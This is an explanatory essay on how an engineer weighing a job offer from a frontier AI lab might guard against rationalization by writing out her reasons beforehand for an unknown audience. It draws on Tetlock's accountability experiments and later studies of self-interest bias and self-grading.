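# Writing out one's reasons for joining an AI lab before deciding: what research on accountability supports

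## The problem and the proposed remedy

An AI lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that develops frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems of the day. Some people who get job offers from these labs think that advanced AI may be very dangerous, possibly a threat to human survival.

An engineer with an offer from an AI lab might be drawn by pay far above what she earns now, work more interesting than anything else open to her, and several friends at the lab who want her to come. She might also argue that if she refuses, the lab will hire someone else, perhaps someone less careful, and that the safety research she would like to do needs access to models that outsiders do not get. But her work may speed up the technology she fears, and after two years among enthusiastic colleagues she may fear it less for no good reason. These are all reasonable considerations,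 and whether she should join depends on the lab, the role and some unsettled disagreements about AI. She can do something about a narrower question, which is whether she is moved by the arguments or by the salary and her friends.

An applicant cannot settle whether to join by assuming that current employees have thought the matter through and are at ease. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown now. By November the reported worries were stronger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, who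 said that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models are safe to release. Some insiders want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Anonymous sources cannot show how common that view is, and both companies replied that they have slowed down for safety or may do so. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, Anthropic itself listed "existential risks to humanity" as a risk factor in its share prospectus, so an applicant there who worries about such risks is worrying about something the company has disclosed to investors.

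### How a sincere reason can be a rationalization

*Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) defines rationalization as a process in which a person favours a conclusion because of some factor, such as self-interest, that is poor evidence for it. The same factor then biases her search for a justification, and she ends up endorsing one that doesn't mention the factor.

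In their example, a woman called Dana buys a newspaper and gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She notices at once. She thinks the man is a fool who shouldn't be selling newspapers if he can't count. She also tells herself that she has been overpaying anyway, because a couple of his papers were wet last week, and that almost everyone keeps the money when a mistake goes their way. If Dana had watched a stranger pocket the same $20, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

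Dana means what she says, so asking her whether she does will not help much. Schwitzgebel and Ellis exclude deliberate lies from their definition of rationalization, which requires the person to accept, at least weakly and for the moment, that her reasons support her belief.

It is also not a fault in itself to start from a conclusion and look for support. If the ice cream industry publishes a study finding that eating a lot of ice cream adds three years to one's life, a reader may fairly expect the study to be bad and look for the flaw. The reader has good grounds for that expectation, whereas Dana starts from her conclusion only because she would like the money.

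Schwitzgebel (2007), in *What is "Rationalization"?*, points out that a person with a sound justification may still be rationalizing if the wrong things guide her in using it. So the engineer may be right to join even if she wanted the money, and her argument for joining may be good without being what moved her.

To diagnose rationalization, Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose two counterfactual tests, and both carry over to a job offer:

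- *Would she have stayed about as confident without this justification?* Suppose the engineer wants to join in order to do safety research, and then learns that the lab means to put her on a product team. If by the next morning she has discovered that product experience is just what safety research needs, and she is as sure as before, then the first argument was not holding up the conclusion.
- *Would the justification have satisfied her without the preference?* Suppose a similar lab offers the same role at half her present salary, in a city where she knows nobody. She can ask whether "someone less careful would take the job" still sounds like enough.

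Both tests can miss rationalization. A strongly motivated person sometimes gives up a conclusion because she can find nothing even passable to say for it, so she passes the first test. A habitual rationalizer sometimes finds reasons that would have convinced her anyway, so she passes the second. Rationalization can also be a matter of degree. Someone who would have leaned slightly towards a view on the merits may hold it with moderate confidence because she wants it to be true. The engineer is more likely to have this problem than Dana's. Dana had never thought about incorrect change before, whereas the engineer may have argued about AI risk for years and have real considerations on both sides, so a bias in how she weighs them would be enough to change her answer.

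### Why she cannot easily tell

In the second test, the engineer asks herself how convincing she would find an argument if she did not want the job. She has to answer using the same judgement that wanting the job may have biased.

Psychologists generally think this bias operates outside awareness. On Schwitzgebel and Ellis's account, a motive can affect which memories and facts come to mind and how strong an intuition feels. To the person reasoning, this feels the same as weighing things up. Many arguments also depend at some point on what seems plausible, and wanting a particular conclusion affects that too. The engineer, for example, can't look up how likely the next candidate is to be less careful than she is. She very much wants one answer to sound right, and she will have to judge by what sounds right to her.

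Schwitzgebel and Ellis think moral and philosophical questions are especially prone to rationalization, because people care about the answers, the world seldom corrects a wrong one, and a long chain of considerations gives bias many places to enter. All three conditions hold for a lab offer. They also argue that intelligence and expertise don't protect against rationalization and may make it worse. In a later blog post, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2018) suggest that this is because people who have learned to avoid obvious errors of reasoning may also have learned to produce subtler rationalizations that they do not notice. They present this as likely but not proven. If they are right, being analytically minded gives the people whom labs recruit little protection, and neither does reading about rationalization.

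The same suspicion applies to people who judge the engineer from outside. People easily see rationalization in those they disagree with, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that diagnosing it quickly can also be a rationalization, a convenient reason to dismiss someone's views. A critic of the labs may risk losing his friends' approval if he stops being a critic. The engineer might have had similar motives if she had turned the offer down.

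*Ex ante coherence shifts* (2020), a short commentary in a psychology journal, describes a form of rationalization that comes before a decision, though the word usually suggests an excuse made afterwards. People distort the attributes of their options until one looks clearly better than the others, and the distortion then drives the choice. An engineer who writes down her reasons a week before accepting may therefore produce a tidy record of a bias she already has. Writing early is not enough unless something also counters the bias while she is thinking.

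### The remedy

The proposed remedy is this: write out the reasons before deciding, for readers whose views you do not know.

The proposed remedy comes from the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues including Jennifer Lerner. In an interview with Beck for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock called it "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". He said it requires that people expect to answer to an audience whom they respect and whose views they do not know, and that they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

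A writer who knows what her readers think can please them by agreeing. If she has already committed herself, she has a position to protect and will find it harder to acknowledge its flaws. When she doesn't know her readers' views and hasn't yet committed herself, the sensible way to prepare is to look for objections to her view before others raise them, which Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports as its central finding that timing and audience do make a difference.

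The remedy leaves the engineer wanting the salary as much as before, but she is no longer the only judge of whether her reasons are good enough. Dana accepted her thoughts about wet newspapers because nobody was going to hear them. If she had expected to explain herself to a stranger whose views on keeping wrong change she didn't know, she would probably have noticed how weak they were.

Whether accountability improves judgement depends a good deal on the details of the arrangement. Tetlock told Beck that most forms do nothing good for judgement and that only quite specialised ones help. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) is a review of the field organised around when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it amplifies bias.

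### What accountability is, and its forms

Accountability, in this literature, is the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs or actions to others. Researchers narrow the definition to fit what they study. *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, by Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, defines it as the expectation of having to explain, justify and defend to another person the grade one gave one's own essay. In both definitions the expectation matters more than the conversation, so a reader may influence an engineer's decision a great deal without ever reading the reasons, but only if the engineer expected a reader before deciding.

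The engineer is already accountable by this definition, whether or not she writes anything. Tetlock and colleagues treat accountability as a feature of practically all everyday decisions, since people nearly always know that someone may ask for their reasons. She will have to give some explanation to her partner, to the manager who made the offer, and to the friends who think the labs are reckless. She does have some choice about the form this accountability takes.

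*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter on the work of intelligence analysts, classifies forms of accountability by who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. With a job offer, the person deciding is clearly the one who must answer, but it is less clear to whom. Her audience may have known or unknown views, may or may not outrank her, and may tolerate dissent or punish it. The hiring manager's view on whether she should join, for example, is obvious. The consequences also vary. A former colleague who reads her reasoning can at worst ask an awkward question, while a close friend can end the friendship.

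The timing of accountability is a separate question. Accountability is pre-decisional if a person knows about it and prepares for it before committing to a choice, and post-decisional if she has to justify a choice she has already committed to.

People can be held accountable for process, which means justifying how they reached a decision, or for outcome, which means answering for how it turned out. Tetlock and Mellers give the case for each. Those who favour process say that blaming analysts for events beyond their control is unfair. They also say it is unwise, because a frightened analyst sticks to the consensus or clings to a bad forecast and insists that only the timing was off. People also game outcome measures. When the food company Heinz paid its division managers a bonus only if earnings rose on the previous year, they moved shipments around and prepaid for services to produce steady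 growth, at a cost to the firm. Those who favour outcomes reply that process rules become ritual, and that analysts under such rules spend their effort on looking rigorous.

The most important outcome of taking a lab job is almost unusable as a standard for judging the decision. Suppose the engineer joins and ten years pass without a disaster. She can say that careful insiders helped prevent one, while a friend who refused a similar offer can say that the danger would have been smaller without people like her. Nobody can rerun the decade to find out. Tetlock and Mellers list several similar difficulties in scoring political forecasts. For instance, a warning that people heed will look mistaken afterwards, and an outside shock can make a sound analysis look foolish.

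A reader can ask about her process, including whether she took the best case against joining seriously, kept what she knows apart from what she assumes, and said how sure she is. US intelligence agencies set similar standards for their analysts. The objection about ritual still applies, since anyone can list pros and cons for show. Some smaller outcomes can be checked within months, such as whether the lab gave her the role it promised, and she can answer for those in the ordinary way.

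### Three documents

People write their reasons for joining a lab in three kinds of text, which are easy to confuse because the same sentences could appear in any of them.

| Document | When the person writes it | Who reads it | Accountability while writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private note | Usually before deciding | Nobody else | None, unless she expects to show it |
| Decision memo | Before deciding, and finished by then | At least one other person | Pre-decisional |
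| Joining statement | Usually after taking the job | The public, including the new employer | Usually post-decisional |

A private note helps a person remember what she thought, but if she expects no one to read it, she is back in Dana's position. A decision memo, which sets out the case for and against the choice, is the document that fits the remedy, provided that she does not already know what its reader wants to hear. A joining statement is a public explanation of why someone has taken a job at an AI lab, and a number of people have published one. Its readers include strangers, whose views the writer does not know, and the writer's new manager, whose views the writer knows very well.

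A text's place in the table depends on the state its author was in when she wrote it. If the engineer finishes a memo in March, accepts the offer in April and publishes the memo unchanged in May, it still gives readers her reasoning from before the decision. If she signs first and writes the memo the following week, she is justifying a commitment, however many doubts she includes.

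## What the experiments found about justifying a view before and after taking it

The case for writing a memo before accepting an offer, rather than in the week after, comes mainly from one experiment that Tetlock and colleagues published in 1989. They ran it to test a theory Tetlock had proposed a few years earlier about how people prepare to explain themselves.

### The social contingency model

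Tetlock's social contingency model of judgment and choice, described in his 1985 book chapter *Accountability*, assumes that people everywhere have to answer for their conduct and generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. It also assumes that people tend to be "cognitive misers", who avoid mental effort when a quick answer will do. How they prepare to explain themselves should then depend on whether they know what the audience thinks and whether they have already taken a position.

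If the engineer is undecided and has to explain her thinking to the hiring manager, whose view she knows, the model predicts that she will conform to that view. Tetlock calls this shortcut the acceptability heuristic. A person adopts the position that the audience will obviously accept, which spares her the work of weighing pros and cons.

With a stranger whose views she can't guess, that shortcut is closed to her, and the model predicts preemptive self-criticism.

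Once she has signed the contract, neither response has much appeal, because adopting the listener's view or volunteering the best arguments against her decision may make her look unwilling to stand by it. According to the model, she will put most of her effort into defensive bolstering, which means coming up with reasons why she was right.

Tetlock and colleagues did not expect everyone to fit just one of these patterns. Someone facing an unknown audience might guess at its views and lean that way while also looking for objections. Or she might skip the thinking and choose the middle of the scale, where she can't disagree sharply with anyone. An engineer who tells a stranger that there are good arguments on both sides may have worked through them, or she may only be avoiding disagreement.

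### The design of the 1989 experiment

The researchers randomly assigned 325 people to eight conditions, about 40 in each. Everyone gave their views on four policies that were controversial at the time: affirmative action quotas, tuition charges at the University of California, a freeze on new American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and capital punishment.

Some participants expected no audience. The experimenter told them that their answers were confidential and untraceable, and that researchers at another institution would analyse them. The rest learned that they would later have to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of them knew nothing about their partner's views, while others were told that their partner was either consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

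Everyone spent five minutes listing thoughts and feelings about an issue, and rated each policy on three seven-point scales, from unfair to fair, from foolish to wise and from bad to good. Some listed their thoughts first and others rated the policies first. Rating the policies counted as taking a stand, because those who expected a conversation also expected their partner to see the ratings and ask about them.

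The experimenter, however, promised everyone, including the people who expected a conversation, that their thought lists would be confidential. This makes it less likely that those people listed objections only to look fair-minded. It also makes the experiment more like writing private notes before a difficult conversation than writing a memo for someone else to read.

### How the researchers scored the thoughts

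Coders score a text's integrative complexity from 1 to 7, based on how many sides or dimensions of a problem the writer recognises (differentiation) and how far the writer connects them (integration). A text can't have integration without differentiation, since there would be nothing to connect. Tetlock (1984) describes people at the simple end of the scale as relying on fixed, one-dimensional rules and a few salient pieces of information.

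Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the scores with participants' answers about capital punishment:

- The answer that scored 1 called it "a barbaric practice", cited the commandment against killing, and wondered why some people find this so hard to understand.
- The answer that scored 3 came from someone "of two minds". Some crimes seemed to cry out for the ultimate penalty, but the courts are not perfect and might execute an innocent person. The writer saw two considerations and left them side by side.
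- The answer that scored 5 traced the disagreement to whether one takes the victim's point of view or the criminal's. The writer allowed that leniency is sometimes justified, and came down in favour of the death penalty only where guilt is beyond doubt and the crime especially vicious.

Scores of 2, 4 and 6 mark transitions between these levels. No list scored a 7, which requires awareness of complex trade-offs between values or complex relationships between ways of looking at the world. Two trained coders agreed closely (a correlation of .87). Where they differed, the researchers used the score from the coder who knew neither the hypotheses nor the condition each text came from.

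The score doesn't depend on which side the writer takes. The person who scored 1 opposed the death penalty and the person who scored 5 supported it, but the scores could as easily have been reversed.

The other measure, the ratio balance index, is simpler. Judges sorted each thought as liberal, conservative or neutral. The researchers then took the number of liberal or conservative thoughts, whichever was larger, and divided it by the number of all thoughts listed:

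ratio balance = larger of (liberal, conservative) ÷ (liberal + conservative + neutral)

If the engineer listed four thoughts in favour of joining and one against, her index would be 4/5, or 0.8. Five in favour and none against would give 1, which is wholly one-sided. Neutral thoughts lower the index as much as opposing ones do, so three thoughts in favour and two neutral ones give 0.6, the same as three in favour and two against. A writer can therefore have a low index without having considered a single objection.

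In this experiment, lists with higher complexity scores were usually less one-sided (a correlation of −.80).

### What people wrote

These are the average scores across the four issues. A higher complexity score means more perspectives and more connections between them, and a higher balance index means a more one-sided list.

| Whom the person expected to face | Complexity, thoughts listed before taking a stand | Complexity, thoughts listed after | Balance index, before | Balance index, after |
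| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

Expecting to face someone whose views they didn't know raised complexity from 1.56 to 2.05 among people who wrote before taking a stand, but lowered it from 1.64 to 1.39 among those who wrote afterwards. Both differences were statistically significant. The people who wrote first and expected to face someone whose views they didn't know also scored higher than every other group. Their advantage was reliable on three of the four issues; they also scored higher on the fourth, tuition, but not reliably.

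The rise was large by the usual standard. The test statistic that Tetlock and colleagues report implies a gap of a little under nine-tenths of a standard deviation, the standard measure of how much people differ from one another. But the scale goes up to 7, and a score of 2 is only the transition between seeing one perspective and seeing two. On average, the best arrangement in the experiment took people about halfway from the "barbaric practice" answer to the "two minds" answer. They also wrote very little, typically two or three thoughts that took a side on each issue. We can't tell from the experiment whether someone who spends a weekend on a memo would do much better than that, or would gain less because they would have noticed the obvious objections anyway.

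The balance index gives weaker support for the claim about writing late. Among people who had already taken a stand, those expecting a partner of unknown views wrote lists about as one-sided as those expecting no audience (0.88 and 0.86). Only those expecting a liberal partner were reliably more one-sided than those with no audience. So the evidence that an unknown audience makes late writers more defensive comes from the complexity score. Late writers with an unknown audience seem to have connected and qualified their thoughts less, but kept about the same balance of points for and against.

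### Everyone knew about the audience beforehand

In the 1989 experiment, the researchers varied when people wrote down their thoughts, not when they learned they would have to explain themselves. People who marked the scales first had already heard whether they would face a partner and what was known about that partner's views. Yet summaries of this research tend to describe defensive bolstering as what happens when people find out too late that they will have to explain themselves. *Recipe for Bias* (O'Brien, 2009), an article about prosecutors, cites the 1989 paper in attributing bolstering to people who learn of their accountability only after taking in the information and committing to a decision.

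If the engineer accepts the job before writing out her reasons, she resembles the people who averaged 1.39, who also knew in advance that they would have to explain themselves. This is so even if she has known for months that friends would ask for her reasons and has always meant to publish something.

A more charitable reading is that those people considered objections before marking the scales, then listed only the reasons for the view they had settled on. The researchers collected the lists afterwards, so they could not see any earlier deliberation. If this is what happened, the decisions may have been fine, but the late lists are poor evidence of how people made them or what they considered.

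### Commitment without an audience

The researchers expected that taking a stand would simplify people's thinking even if nobody was going to ask about it. People like their thoughts to agree with what they have done, and marking a scale might be enough to start them tidying up. The complexity scores did not bear this out. Among people who expected no audience, those who wrote after taking a stand scored 1.64 and those who wrote before scored 1.56, a difference well within chance. (One sentence of the paper swaps these two figures, but its other comparisons agree with the table.)

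So private commitment did not reduce complexity by itself. The drop appeared when people had taken a stand and also expected to defend it.

Private commitment may still have had some effect. Participants were mostly liberal, and those who had already taken a stand listed more liberal thoughts (2.16 per issue against 1.72) and slightly fewer conservative ones. People with no audience also listed more liberal thoughts after taking a stand (2.26 against 1.75), although Tetlock and colleagues tested the difference only across all the audiences together. Participants' thoughts also matched their ratings more closely when they gave the ratings first. People may therefore begin to gather some supporting reasons once they have decided, whether or not anyone is listening. Ticking a box about tuition is also a much smaller commitment than resigning from a job and moving to another city, so the experiment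 is weak reassurance for an engineer who writes out her reasons privately after accepting the job.

### Conformity took some thought

When people wrote first and knew their partner's views, their ratings moved towards those views. On a scale where 7 is most liberal, people with no audience averaged 4.80, people expecting a liberal averaged 5.49, and people expecting a conservative averaged 4.37. People expecting a partner of unknown views averaged 4.68, so their more complex thinking hardly changed the average opinion.

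People who marked the scales straight away, without time to write first, gave nearly the same ratings whatever the audience. Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to conform too, because they thought conformity was nearly automatic. The researchers concluded that people conformed by trying to see the issue as their partner would while preparing for the conversation. This brought the partner's reasons to mind, and people then found those reasons more persuasive. When the researchers adjusted statistically for the thoughts people had listed, the shift in ratings shrank but did not disappear.

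Starting early therefore doesn't protect a writer who knows her reader's views. The engineer who drafts her reasons for the hiring manager two weeks before deciding is in the only situation where participants' opinions moved towards their audience's. She could come to sincerely believe his arguments after spending two weeks imagining how he sees things.

This may also explain an odd result in the table. People who wrote first for a conservative partner produced lists as balanced as those who wrote for an unknown one (0.74 and 0.75), but scored clearly lower on complexity (1.76 against 2.05). Since most participants leaned liberal, thinking about a conservative's point of view would add conservative thoughts to a mostly liberal list and make it look more even. Similarly, a critic of the labs who writes for an enthusiastic manager could produce a balanced list of pros and cons by adding what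 the manager wants to hear.

Tetlock and colleagues also tested whether personality affected how people responded. More dogmatic participants wrote somewhat less complex thoughts overall. But they were no less likely than others to criticise their own views when writing for an unknown partner before taking a position, and no more defensive when writing after taking one. The researchers regarded these tests as exploratory, and most of their predictions about personality failed.

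People who expected the conversation rated their nervousness at 4.30 on a seven-point scale, against 3.11 for those who didn't, and they felt more embarrassed and uncomfortable. But they also said they liked the experiment more and had more fun.

### Complexity and being right

These results do not show that the people who scored 2.05 had better opinions about nuclear weapons or tuition. The researchers had no correct answers to compare the opinions with, and integrative complexity does not measure correctness. A writer can consider two perspectives and misjudge both. If one side of a question is weak, a writer who takes it seriously will score higher than one who dismisses it, and may be further from the truth.

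The score can also reflect how a person chooses to talk. In his interview with Beck, Tetlock said that coders rate a president's rhetoric as more complex when it is full of qualifiers such as "however", "although" and "but". A skilled speaker can add these without changing how he thinks. Participants in the 1989 study had less reason to do this than someone giving a speech, because their lists were confidential, but the limitation applies to any text people write to impress.

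Testing whether accountability makes people more accurate, or at least less prone to known errors, requires tasks with detectable errors. Tetlock had run several studies using such tasks before 1989.

### Learning of the audience before or after the evidence

In these experiments, people received evidence about a person or a case and then made a judgement. The important difference was whether they learned before or only after seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgement.

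In a 1983 study, participants read the evidence in a murder case. People in such tasks often show a primacy effect, where what they read first influences their conclusion too much. The defendant looks guiltier if the incriminating evidence comes first than if the same evidence comes last. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, report that accountability eliminated this effect and improved people's memory of the evidence. People benefited if they knew before reading that they would have to justify themselves. Those who found out afterwards had already formed an impression shaped by what they read first.

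In a 1985 study, Tetlock examined overattribution, the tendency to attribute too much of someone's behaviour to his character or opinions and too little to his situation. In-Mind's *Why do we so often ignore the influence of situations on behavior?* describes the classic version of the task, in which participants read essays in favour of Fidel Castro. They inferred that the writer was pro-Castro even when they knew that he had no choice about which side to take. Tetlock found that accountability reduced this error by making people more sensitive to the pressures on the writer. Again, the improvement depended on people knowing, before they read the essay, that they would be held accountable.

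The third study is the most useful for judging accuracy, because its questions had right answers. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed participants how real people had answered 16 items of a personality test. The participants then predicted how the same people had answered 16 other items, and said how confident they were. Some participants expected to remain anonymous, some knew before seeing the first 16 answers that they would have to justify their responses, and some learned this after seeing them.

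Those who knew beforehand did better than both of the other groups. They formed more complex impressions of the test-takers and predicted their answers more accurately, and their confidence better matched their accuracy. People are often overconfident, and in this study being accountable from the start reduced that. Tetlock and Boettger add that the greater complexity of people's thoughts statistically accounted for the more accurate predictions and better-matched confidence. This suggests that complex thinking can help people get things right, at least when the evidence is mixed and a hasty reader would ignore part of it.

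Some people in Tetlock and Kim's study had already taken in the evidence when they learned they would have to justify their views. They did not gain these benefits, although nobody had asked them to defend an earlier public position. If a reader skims the answers that don't fit her first impression, she can't easily weigh them properly later, because she may not remember them.

The engineer has been reading and arguing about AI for years, mostly without thinking about justifying her conclusions to a stranger. If she decides tonight to write a memo, then for most of what she knows, she is like the people who learned late that they would have to justify their views. She can be like those who knew from the start only for evidence she has yet to gather, such as what the team tells her about the role or what the lab has published about its safety commitments.

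The 1989 experiment is more encouraging for her. Its participants presumably also arrived with some opinions about capital punishment, and the researchers gave them no new evidence, yet expecting an unknown audience made their thoughts more complex. So a person can find objections among things she already knows, provided she writes before taking a stand. The experiment does not show whether objections found this way improve the decision, as advance notice improved the predictions in Tetlock and Kim's study.

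Most of this work came from one research programme, though Tetlock and colleagues cite three other groups of researchers who reported similar reductions in bias. An earlier experiment by Tetlock, also from 1983, found the same rise in complexity when people did not know their audience's views, so that result did not rest on the 1989 study alone.

The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. Tetlock and Boettger point out that the studies showing less bias all used problems in which more complex thinking was likely to help. People who overrate the first thing they read, or ignore the pressure on an essay writer, judge better when they take more into account. But when the extra information is worthless, considering it makes judgement worse. In Tetlock and Boettger's own experiment, accountability increased an error of this kind, the dilution effect.

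### Which audiences help

In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock listed the conditions under which accountability is most likely to make people think harder and more self-critically. People should learn that they will have to justify their opinion before they form it, and they should not know the audience's views. The audience should be reasonably well informed, want accuracy, care more about how people reached a judgement than about what it was, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

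The condition about opinions is better read as describing the most favourable case. Taken literally, it would rule out the engineer and almost anyone else with an offer from a lab, since people seldom apply to a company they have no opinion about. The 1989 participants show that people can benefit even when they already hold some opinions, as long as they have not yet declared one for the occasion.

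The requirements about the audience make sense if the benefit comes from anticipating objections. A reader who knows nothing about AI labs may not notice that the engineer has left out how her work could speed up development, and if she expects this, she has less reason to address it. She has more objections to prepare for when her reader follows the field closely and she can't predict his conclusion.

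An audience that wants a persuasive case has a different effect from one that wants the truth. O'Brien randomly assigned participants to review a criminal case under different systems of accountability. Those who expected others to judge how persuasive a case they could make against a suspect found the evidence against him more compelling than other participants did, even before they had presented anything. Setting out to write the best possible argument for joining could affect the engineer in the same way, even if she starts months before the deadline and shows it to a stranger.

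Beck quotes a warning from the review that people who sense an illegitimate audience trying to influence their beliefs may assert their own views "even more vigorously", or stop engaging with the task. If an anonymous account demands to know how the engineer can live with herself, she is more likely to get angry at the account than to examine her assumptions. She may also be able to predict its opinion.

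Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, returned to the question of when accountability helps. They argued that it has no simple answer and proposed a framework of individual, interpersonal and institutional factors.

Tetlock warned Beck in 2017 that most forms of accountability do not help. He also doubted how far findings apply outside the laboratory, where an experimenter decides who must answer to whom and under what rules. In ordinary life, people usually answer to several audiences at once, and those audiences try to influence them in return. Tetlock said that too many audiences can lead to "analysis paralysis". Some people make what he calls elastic-band shifts, moving towards an audience's view while that audience is present and returning to their earlier view when it has gone.

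Even the three responses become hard to tell apart. Tetlock noted that one observer may call a politician's self-criticism thoughtful while another calls it flip-flopping, and that bolstering can be mistaken for principle. Participants in the 1989 study expected a single conversation with a stranger, whereas the engineer has several audiences, perhaps all in the same week, and already knows what most of them think.

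## Where accountability fails or makes judgment worse

People in the experiments described so far had little to gain from reaching one conclusion rather than another, such as that a stranger really admired Fidel Castro. The engineer will earn much more if she decides that joining the lab is right. A method that helps people who are merely hasty may not help someone who badly wants a particular conclusion.

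Several research groups have tested accountability on people with something to gain, and their results conflict. Other experiments suggest that having to give reasons can make a person's judgement worse even when they have no stake in the outcome.

### Judging a wrongdoer who does you a favour

Some of the most direct tests are in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (Lu, Miazek and Bocian, 2025). Self-interest bias is the tendency to judge conduct more leniently when one gains from it. Participants judged someone else's character, not a choice of their own, but the engineer has to judge character too. Whether she should join depends partly on whether the lab's leaders are honest and will keep their promises about safety, and they would be paying her.

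In the first study, participants copied out tongue twisters against the clock for a £1 bonus, supposedly alongside another player. A third person, the "decider", would then fine both players for their mistakes. The researchers told every participant that her error rate was 23.4% and the other player's was 12.1%. For some participants, the decider took 25p from them and 75p from the more accurate player, which was unfair but convenient for the participant. For the rest, the fines were reversed. Neither the decider nor the other player existed, but scripted chat room messages made them seem real.

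Participants then rated how just, moral, reliable, honest and trustworthy the decider was, from 1 to 7. Those who had profited from the unfair decision gave an average rating of 4.35, and those who had lost out from the fair one gave 3.88. The gap was 0.30 standard deviations, with 50p at stake.

Half the participants had first read a short explanation of the self-interest bias, with advice to judge people by whether they keep to norms such as fairness. This group rated the unfair decider 4.06 and the fair one 4.32, a difference that could easily be chance. Lu and colleagues conclude that teaching people about the bias eliminated it. But the group's judgment had improved only partly. They had stopped favouring the unfair decider, but they did not reliably prefer the fair one, whom someone with no money involved would presumably rate clearly higher.

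(The paper's abstract gives 668 participants for this study. The researchers recruited 784 and excluded 96, which leaves 688, and the statistical tests in the text fit that number.)

The second study used the same game to test accountability. The researchers told half the participants at the outset that they would have to share their impressions afterwards. Once these participants had seen the decider's decision, they were reminded that they would have to justify their judgements, and they later wrote out their reasons. The others were told that their answers were confidential and that the researchers would not see them. Participants still rated the unfair decider who had helped them above the fair one who had not, and having to give reasons made no reliable difference.

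In the later studies, participants read short stories about people who cheated in an exam, took bribes or violated software copyright. The wrongdoing either served the participant's interests or did not. Participants in the accountable groups expected an experimenter to ask for their reasons in an audio-recorded interview.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers compared | Size of the bias (d) | Did the bias shrink? |
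| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 688 | A lesson about the bias, or none | 0.30 without the lesson | Yes, it disappeared |
| 2 | 967 | Written justification, or confidentiality | 0.14 | No |
| 3 | 644 | A recorded interview, or no mention of one | 0.39 | No |
| 4 | 628 | An interview about norms of justice, or an ordinary interview | 0.25 | No |
| 5 | 641 | The lesson, an interview about process or outcome, both, or neither | 0.29 | No |

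The three accountability studies described in the abstract (Studies 2 to 4) are weaker evidence than you might expect from their 2,239 participants. Everyone in Study 4 was accountable, so it could only compare two kinds of accountability. In Study 3, participants rated whether they expected to have to explain themselves on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant "I am not sure". Those who had been promised an interview averaged 5.50, and those who had heard nothing about one averaged 4.61. The two groups differed less than the design intended, which would have made any effect of accountability harder to see.

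Study 2 is more persuasive on this point. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect an effect the size of the lesson's in Study 1. If accountability had worked as well as the lesson, they would probably have detected it, although the bias in Study 2 was small to begin with, so there was less of it to remove.

The bias persisted in these studies even though participants knew before judging that they would have to explain themselves, and nobody had told them what the experimenter thought. Those are the two conditions emphasized in the remedy.

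The lesson on self-interest bias worked in Study 1 but had no reliable effect in Study 5, alone or combined with accountability. Lu and colleagues suspect the results differed because Study 1 compared a helpful wrongdoer with someone who had acted fairly, while every character in Study 5 had done wrong. The researchers could also have missed a modest reduction in the bias in Study 5, because they chose the sample size to detect the bias itself and divided participants into twelve groups of about 53. An engineer might benefit from reading about self-interest bias on the morning she decides, but the evidence from these two studies is mixed.

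### Why having to explain may not have helped

Lu and colleagues say that their results apply especially to accountability without external scrutiny or consequences. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. These participants may feel anonymous whatever the instructions say, and may assume that no one will enforce an interview. Lu and colleagues recommend adding peer review, oversight by superiors or public scrutiny, but they did not test any of these.

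They also suggest that the money may affect a person's judgement without her noticing, which would be harder to fix. Asking for her reasons may then only send her looking for some. In Study 2, those who gained from the unfair decision saw it as fairer than the others saw the fair decision. Someone who believes an unfair decision is fair can defend it honestly to the interviewer and has no reason to be nervous.

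The engineer's reasons for joining are also much better than Dana's wet newspapers, and a sensible stranger who hears them may well nod.

### Two cases where accountability restrained people

Sedikides and colleagues got a better result when they studied a different tendency, thinking too well of one's own work. Students wrote a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars, then graded it themselves. Before grading, some learned that they would have to explain and defend their grades to someone described as a prize-winning doctoral student in logic and English composition.

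In the first experiment, with 77 students, those who expected to face Becker gave themselves an average of 6.31 on a nine-point scale, and the others gave themselves 6.82. In the second, on an eleven-point scale, the respective averages were 7.71 and 9.43. Accountability lowered the grades in that experiment even when Becker was a high-school student with no special knowledge of essays.

The third experiment separated having to give reasons from being identifiable. Students who expected to defend their grades to Becker under their own names averaged 7.21. Those who expected to justify their grades in writing, which Becker would read without learning who they were, averaged 7.94. That was not reliably different from the 8.27 average of students who did not have to justify anything.

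A fourth experiment varied Becker's reputation. Students who had to defend their grades to Becker averaged 6.37 when they believed Becker was very judgemental. When they believed Becker was relaxed and would form no impression of the essay, they averaged 7.78, almost the same as the 7.79 for students who were not accountable. An engineer who picks the kindest person she knows to read her reasons may therefore get very little from the exercise.

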